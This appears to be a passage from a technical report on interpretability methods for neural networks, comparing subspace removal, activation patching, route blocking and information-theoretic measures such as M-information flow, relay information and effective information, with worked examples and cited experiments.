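*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a similar comparison in small transformers trained on bracket sequences, with a subspace chosen by a probe (a decoder trained on the activations) instead of a regression. Removing 2, 4 or 8 dimensions of the probe's subspace, which represented distances, had practically no effect on accuracy, but removing a random subspace of the same rank reduced it substantially. The random subspaces may not have matched the probe's in variance, so deleting them may have removed more activity. Still, the model evidently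 made little use of a subspace from which the probe could decode distances. A subspace found by regression could fail the test in the same way.

### What each outcome implies

The next table compares the effects of removing the predictive subspace with those of removing the random subspaces.

| Effect on the target | Effect on the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| larger | larger | The target uses this activity, and the output depends on it |
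| larger | no larger | The target uses it, but later layers ignore the change or compensate for it |
| no larger | larger | The activity affects the output by a route that bypasses the target |
| no larger | no larger | A shared input explains the prediction, or the target gets the same information from elsewhere |

Even when both effects are larger, the output may depend on the source through another layer. To check this, one can change the source but restore the target to its original value. If the output recovers, the effect passed through the target.

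Compensation can hide a real influence. Suppose two units both equal 1 when a feature is present, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise. The target outputs 1 if their sum is at least 1. Replacing either unit with its average of 0.5 never changes the target, because the other unit still determines whether the sum reaches 1. Replacing both makes the target always output 1. An analyst who tested the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the target.

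Language models seem to contain a lot of this redundancy. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every attention head in four Llama 3 models by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They fitted all the numbers jointly to maximize the model's performance on a task, with a small added pressure either to keep heads or to remove them. A head that stayed active despite pressure to remove it counted as helpful. On a set of syntax problems, 68–73% of heads were helpful in at least one of ten fits, depending on the model, but at most 1.5% were helpful in all ten. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, with little overlap between them. The effect of removing a head therefore depends on which other heads remain. The set of helpful heads was more fixed for mathematics problems, where 18–38% of heads were helpful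 in every fit.

The opposite error occurs when the intervention creates activity that the network never normally produces. Suppose a source unit $s$ is always either $-1$ or $+1$, and the target is $1 - s^2$. The target is 0 on every real input, so it receives no information from $s$. But replacing $s$ with its average of 0, a value it never takes on real inputs, changes the target to 1.

The replacement value also matters when a unit's output is constant. If a unit outputs 1 on every input, it carries no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that constant. Setting the unit to zero could considerably harm the network's performance, while setting it to its average would change nothing. For this reason, Wang preferred averages to zeros when removing attention heads. Replacing a head's output with its average leaves a constant in the residual stream but removes the part that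 depends on the input.

Another option is to replace the activity in the subspace with that from a different real input $h^*$:

$$h' = h + QQ^\top(h^* - h).$$

Researchers call this transplant activation patching. It would avoid the false effect in the $1 - s^2$ example, because $s$ would always be $-1$ or $+1$. If the two inputs are independent, the squared change to the source is on average twice as large as with removal, so the random subspaces must be patched too. The combined activation can still be unnatural. For example, values in the predictive subspace from a French text may not fit with values in the private dimensions from an English one.

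Patching results can also be easier to interpret, because the analyst can predict what the model should do. In the bracket study, the researchers replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, one layer and position at a time, and found where this restored the right answer.

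### Testing a single route

Changing the source layer affects everything downstream, so it doesn't show which route the information took. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests individual routes in a transformer that computes a two-digit answer from three numbers. It blocks a route by setting the raw attention scores from an output position to one input digit to $-10^9$, which reduces that attention to zero, and leaves all other connections unchanged. Blocking progressively more layers, first from the bottom up and then from the top down, shows at which layers the output needs access to the digit.

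They also patched the route instead of blocking it, replacing the digit's key and value vectors with those from a second prompt that differed in only one of the three numbers and had a different answer. If the model then gives the second prompt's answer, the route carries information about that number that the model uses. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage can lower accuracy but is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer.

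The converse of removing the activity that supposedly matters is to keep only that activity. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) does this for single MLP neurons in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It ranks the earlier components that feed a neuron, keeps the top $K$ along with the token and position embeddings, and replaces the direct contributions of all the others with their averages. If the neuron's input still follows its original value, the kept components are sufficient to determine it. The same test for a predictive subspace would replace the private dimensions with their averages. Keeping activity complements removing it because redundant activity can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the example of two identical units, where either one alone is sufficient.

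### Following one message

These tests show what the information is about only if the analyst chooses inputs that differ in a known way. M-information flow, which Venkatesh and colleagues defined in 2019, is always about a specific message $M$. The analyst first chooses $M$, such as the class of an image, and then asks which parts of the network carry information about it.

Defining a unit as carrying the message $M$ if its activity depends on $M$ misses information that units carry only jointly. For example, let $M$ and $Z$ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $M \oplus Z$ (exclusive-or) be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose one unit outputs $M \oplus Z$ and another outputs $Z$. Each output is independent of $M$, because $M \oplus Z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $M$ is. But the next layer can recover $M$ exactly by applying exclusive-or again, since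 $(M \oplus Z) \oplus Z = M$. Under this definition, the message would vanish at one layer and reappear at the next. A linear regression of $M$ on the two units would also miss it, with an $R^2$ of 0.

Conditioning on the other unit solves the problem. Here $I(M; M \oplus Z) = 0$ but $I(M; M \oplus Z \mid Z) = 1$ bit, because $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ together determine $M$. Choosing which other units to condition on is harder. The table shows whether a unit provides information about $M$ under each choice.

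| What the units in the layer carry | On its own | Given one other unit | Given all other units | Given some set of other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | no | no | yes | yes |
| two copies each of $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ | no | yes | no | yes |

One other unit isn't enough when two random bits mask the message. Conditioning on all the others fails when each unit has a copy, because the copy already provides whatever the unit could add. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that information about $M$ flows through a connection $E$ if there is some set $S$ of other connections at the same time step, possibly empty, for which

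$$I\big(M;\, X(E) \mid X(S)\big) > 0,$$

where $X$ stands for the signals that the connections carry.

With this definition, a message that is absent from every connection at one step can't reappear later. The team also proves that if a unit's output depends on the message, an unbroken path of connections with M-information flow leads from the input to that unit. A drawback is that, in the exclusive-or example, the connection carrying $Z$ has M-information flow, although $Z$ is a random bit that the network generated without reference to $M$. No measure based on recordings alone could avoid this, because $Z$ and $M \oplus Z$ have the same statistical relation to $M$ and to each other.

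### Flow without effect, and effect without flow

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two counterexamples to the idea that M-information flow must predict the effect of an intervention. The first is a unit that correlates strongly with the message but whose outgoing weights are all zero. The unit has a large flow, but removing it has no effect.

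The second is a gate. Let one unit $M$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let another unit $W$ independently be 0 or $-2$ with equal probability. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(M + W)$, which equals $M$ when $W = 0$ and 0 when $W = -2$. If the layer contains only these two units, $W$ has no M-information flow, because it reveals nothing about $M$ whether or not the other unit's value is known. But removing $W$ keeps the gate open and raises the output's information about $M$ from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. In a transformer, a head that controls where another head attends could play the same role.

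No theorem can therefore guarantee that large flows identify good targets for intervention, and Venkatesh and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. For this they needed a measure of how much information flows, so they took the largest value over all sets $S$ of other units in the layer:

$$F_M(V) = \max_{S}\ I\big(M;\, X(V) \mid X(S)\big).$$

All the connections leaving a unit carry the same activation, so the team multiplied the unit's flow by the absolute value of each connection's weight to get a separate flow for each connection. They describe this last step as heuristic.

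To estimate the information, they trained classifiers to predict the message from the activations. If a classifier predicts a balanced binary message with accuracy $a$, the activations contain at least $1 - H_b(1-a)$ bits about it, where $H_b$ is the entropy of a binary variable. An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits. Conditional information is the difference between two such estimates, so it isn't itself a lower bound. It sometimes came out negative, and the team set those values to zero. The maximum also takes a lot of computation in large layers, because the number of possible sets of other units for each unit grows from four in a layer of three to $2^{767}$ in a layer of 768.

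### Pruning a network according to its flows

The experiment tracked two messages: the correct label, which the network should predict, and a protected attribute, such as sex, which should not influence its decisions. It measured bias by how well one could guess the attribute from the network's output.

The first networks had three inputs, one hidden layer of three units and two outputs. The team trained 100 of them on the same artificial data, with different initial weights. Two of the three inputs were useful for predicting the label in only one of the two groups defined by the attribute, which made the networks biased. The third was equally useful in both groups. The team used half of the 10,000 data points for training and half for measuring the flows.

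The team then gradually reduced the weights of the units or connections with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. On average, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. When they used the opposite ratio as a control, accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose. They suggest that other connections, probably from more biased units, compensated for the pruned ones. The same kind of compensation can hide an effect in a removal test.

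The contrast between the two ratios is good evidence that the flows contain useful information. Both ratios account for weight size in the same way, so the weights alone can't explain why one reduced bias and the other increased it. In networks trained on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, with sex as the protected attribute, random pruning gave results between those for the two ratios, as one would expect if the flows matter.

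Predicting the effect of pruning a single connection was much harder. The next table gives the correlation between each connection's flow and the change in accuracy or bias after removing it. A negative correlation means that removing connections with larger flows caused larger drops.

| Data and hidden layers | Label flow, first layer | Label flow, last layer | Attribute flow, first layer | Attribute flow, last layer |
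|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one layer of 3 units | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census, one layer of 3 units | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census, two layers of 3 units | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, five layers of 6 units | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

The weights could explain part of this result, because a connection's flow is proportional to its weight and removing a large weight tends to have a large effect. Correlating the effects with the weights alone would show how much the information estimates add. The correlations are weak in the last layer because the two output units represent the two possible answers and so carry the same information, but removing one connection affects only one of them.

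The network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) had to tell 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. The strongest correlation between flow and effect in any layer was $-0.19$, so flow accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the effects. Venkatesh and colleagues think the correlation was weak because removing one connection does little in a network of this size. Another possible reason is that the measure gives two identical units the same large flow even if the network could do without either one. Pruning whole groups of connections still produced a trade-off like those in the smaller networks, so the flows may be better for choosing groups than for ranking single connections. Even this larger network had only 30 hidden units, and the results may not extend to language models.

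The approach has also had some success in a recurrent network. *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making* (Mahon and Venkatesh, 2023) measured M-information flow in a network trained on a task where the context determines which part of the input is relevant. The flows showed that individual units specialised in particular messages and that the context selected the response. They also predicted how interventions would change the network's decisions. This is encouraging because the second counterexample, where flow and effect can differ, also involves gating by context, although the study covers only one task.

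### Using regression to make the measure practical

M-information flow needs an estimate of conditional information for many sets of units, which is rarely possible with real recordings. Merkley, Grover and colleagues (2024), in *Message-Relevant Dimension Reduction of Neural Populations*, call the original definitions impractical for noisy data with many dimensions. They first use linear regression to find the direction in each population that is most correlated with the message. They then remove that direction and repeat the regression to find the next one. A population $C_1$ "M-forwards" to $C_2$ if

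$$I(M; C_2 \mid C_1) = 0,$$

which means that $C_2$ contains no information about the message beyond what is in $C_1$.

In a pilot experiment, researchers deflected a mouse's whisker by different angles and recorded from two brain areas that process touch. They reduced each area's activity to a single signal and tested whether either signal depended on the angle after accounting for the other. The results suggested that information about the whisker reached one area without passing through the other, which agrees with the anatomy. But a single signal omits some of an area's activity, so the remaining dependence could come from information that passed through the other area along directions the reduction discarded.

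In a plain feedforward network, a whole layer always M-forwards to the next one, because the next layer has no other input. The condition is more useful for a predictive subspace. If the target has information about the message beyond that in the subspace, the low-rank map has missed part of the flow. The analyst can then increase the rank or look for a nonlinear relation before running the removal test.

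### Information relays and knockouts

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure that is closer to the effect of removing units. They divide a hidden layer into a set $Y_R$, which may relay information from input to output, and the remaining units $Y_0$. The relay information is

$$I_R = I(X_{\mathrm{in}};\, X_{\mathrm{out}};\, Y_R \mid Y_0),$$

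the information that the input's class, the network's answer and the set $Y_R$ all share, given the other units. The hidden layer determines the answer completely, so $I_R$ equals $I(X_{\mathrm{in}}; X_{\mathrm{out}} \mid Y_0)$ if one measures the activations exactly. In other words, it is the information about the class that the answer contains but the remaining units don't.

Conditioning on all the other units fails for M-information flow, because it makes copies of a message undetectable, but it is useful for predicting the effect of removing a unit. If two units are identical, each has zero relay information on its own, and removing only one may have no effect. Tracking a message through every copy therefore requires a different definition from predicting the effect of a removal.

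Hintze and Adami tested the measure on two networks that recognised handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden units. One was an ordinary network, and the other combined ten separate networks, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise one digit. They therefore knew in advance which units in the combined network should relay information about which digit. They reduced each unit's activation to one of two states to make the information easier to estimate.

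For all of the roughly one million possible sets of units, they compared the relay information about a digit with the effect of setting those units to zero. They included set size in the regression because larger sets both relay more information and do more damage when removed. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the effect in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The sets overlap heavily, so they aren't a million independent tests. The link is still stronger than most of the links found for single connections in the pruning experiment, although label flow in the first layer of the small census network explained about 59% of the variance, more than the 45% for the ordinary network here. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the remaining units are less able to compensate, and so hide the effect, when many units are removed at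 once.

In the composite network, the method found the right pair of units for each digit. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many units, and units that relayed information often weren't essential on their own. This makes the smallest relay set harder to find. The algorithm starts with all the units and repeatedly drops the one whose removal loses the least information. If a set of two units and a set of three carry the same message, the algorithm may end with either, depending on which unit it drops first. The algorithm took about 30 seconds for 20 units, while checking every set took about 24 hours.

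### Injecting noise into a layer

Effective information measures influence without using real inputs at all. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, replace the activations of a layer $L_1$ with random values, chosen independently for each unit and spread evenly over its range. They then measure how much information the next layer contains about those values:

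$$EI = I(L_1; L_2) \quad \text{when } L_1 \text{ is random noise}.$$

The analyst generates the noise, so no shared input can explain the result. Any information that reaches $L_2$ must have come from $L_1$.

Effective information equals sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity adds up the information that each connection would transmit if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the information lost because connections overlap. For example, suppose two units are each $-1$ or $+1$ at random, and the target is their sum. Each connection alone would transmit 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. But the sum is 0 half the time, and the target then doesn't reveal which unit was positive. The effective information is therefore 1.5 bits, and the degeneracy is 0.5 bits.

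The measure also shows that the largest weight isn't always the most informative. With a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, a single connection transmits the most information at a weight of about 2.72. At higher weights, most inputs push the unit close to its maximum, so its output carries less information about them. In small networks trained to classify flowers and handwritten digits, effective information changed most when the training error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks had begun to overfit.

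Effective information measures what a layer could transmit, which may differ from what it does transmit on real data. In the report's first example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal on every real input, so their difference never affects the target $t_2$. Independent noise makes them differ half the time, and the measure counts the resulting changes in $t_2$ as influence. Mattsson and colleagues deliberately made the measure independent of the data because they wanted to study properties that might explain how networks respond to new inputs. An analyst who wants to know what passes between two layers on ordinary text would do better to patch in activity from other real texts.

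The calculation is also hard to do for large layers because it requires the joint distribution of all the units in both layers. Mattsson and colleagues used ten million noise samples for networks whose hidden layers had five or six units, and shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels to keep the input layer small enough. If each activation falls into one of eight bins, a layer of six units has 262,144 possible states, and each added unit multiplies that number by eight.
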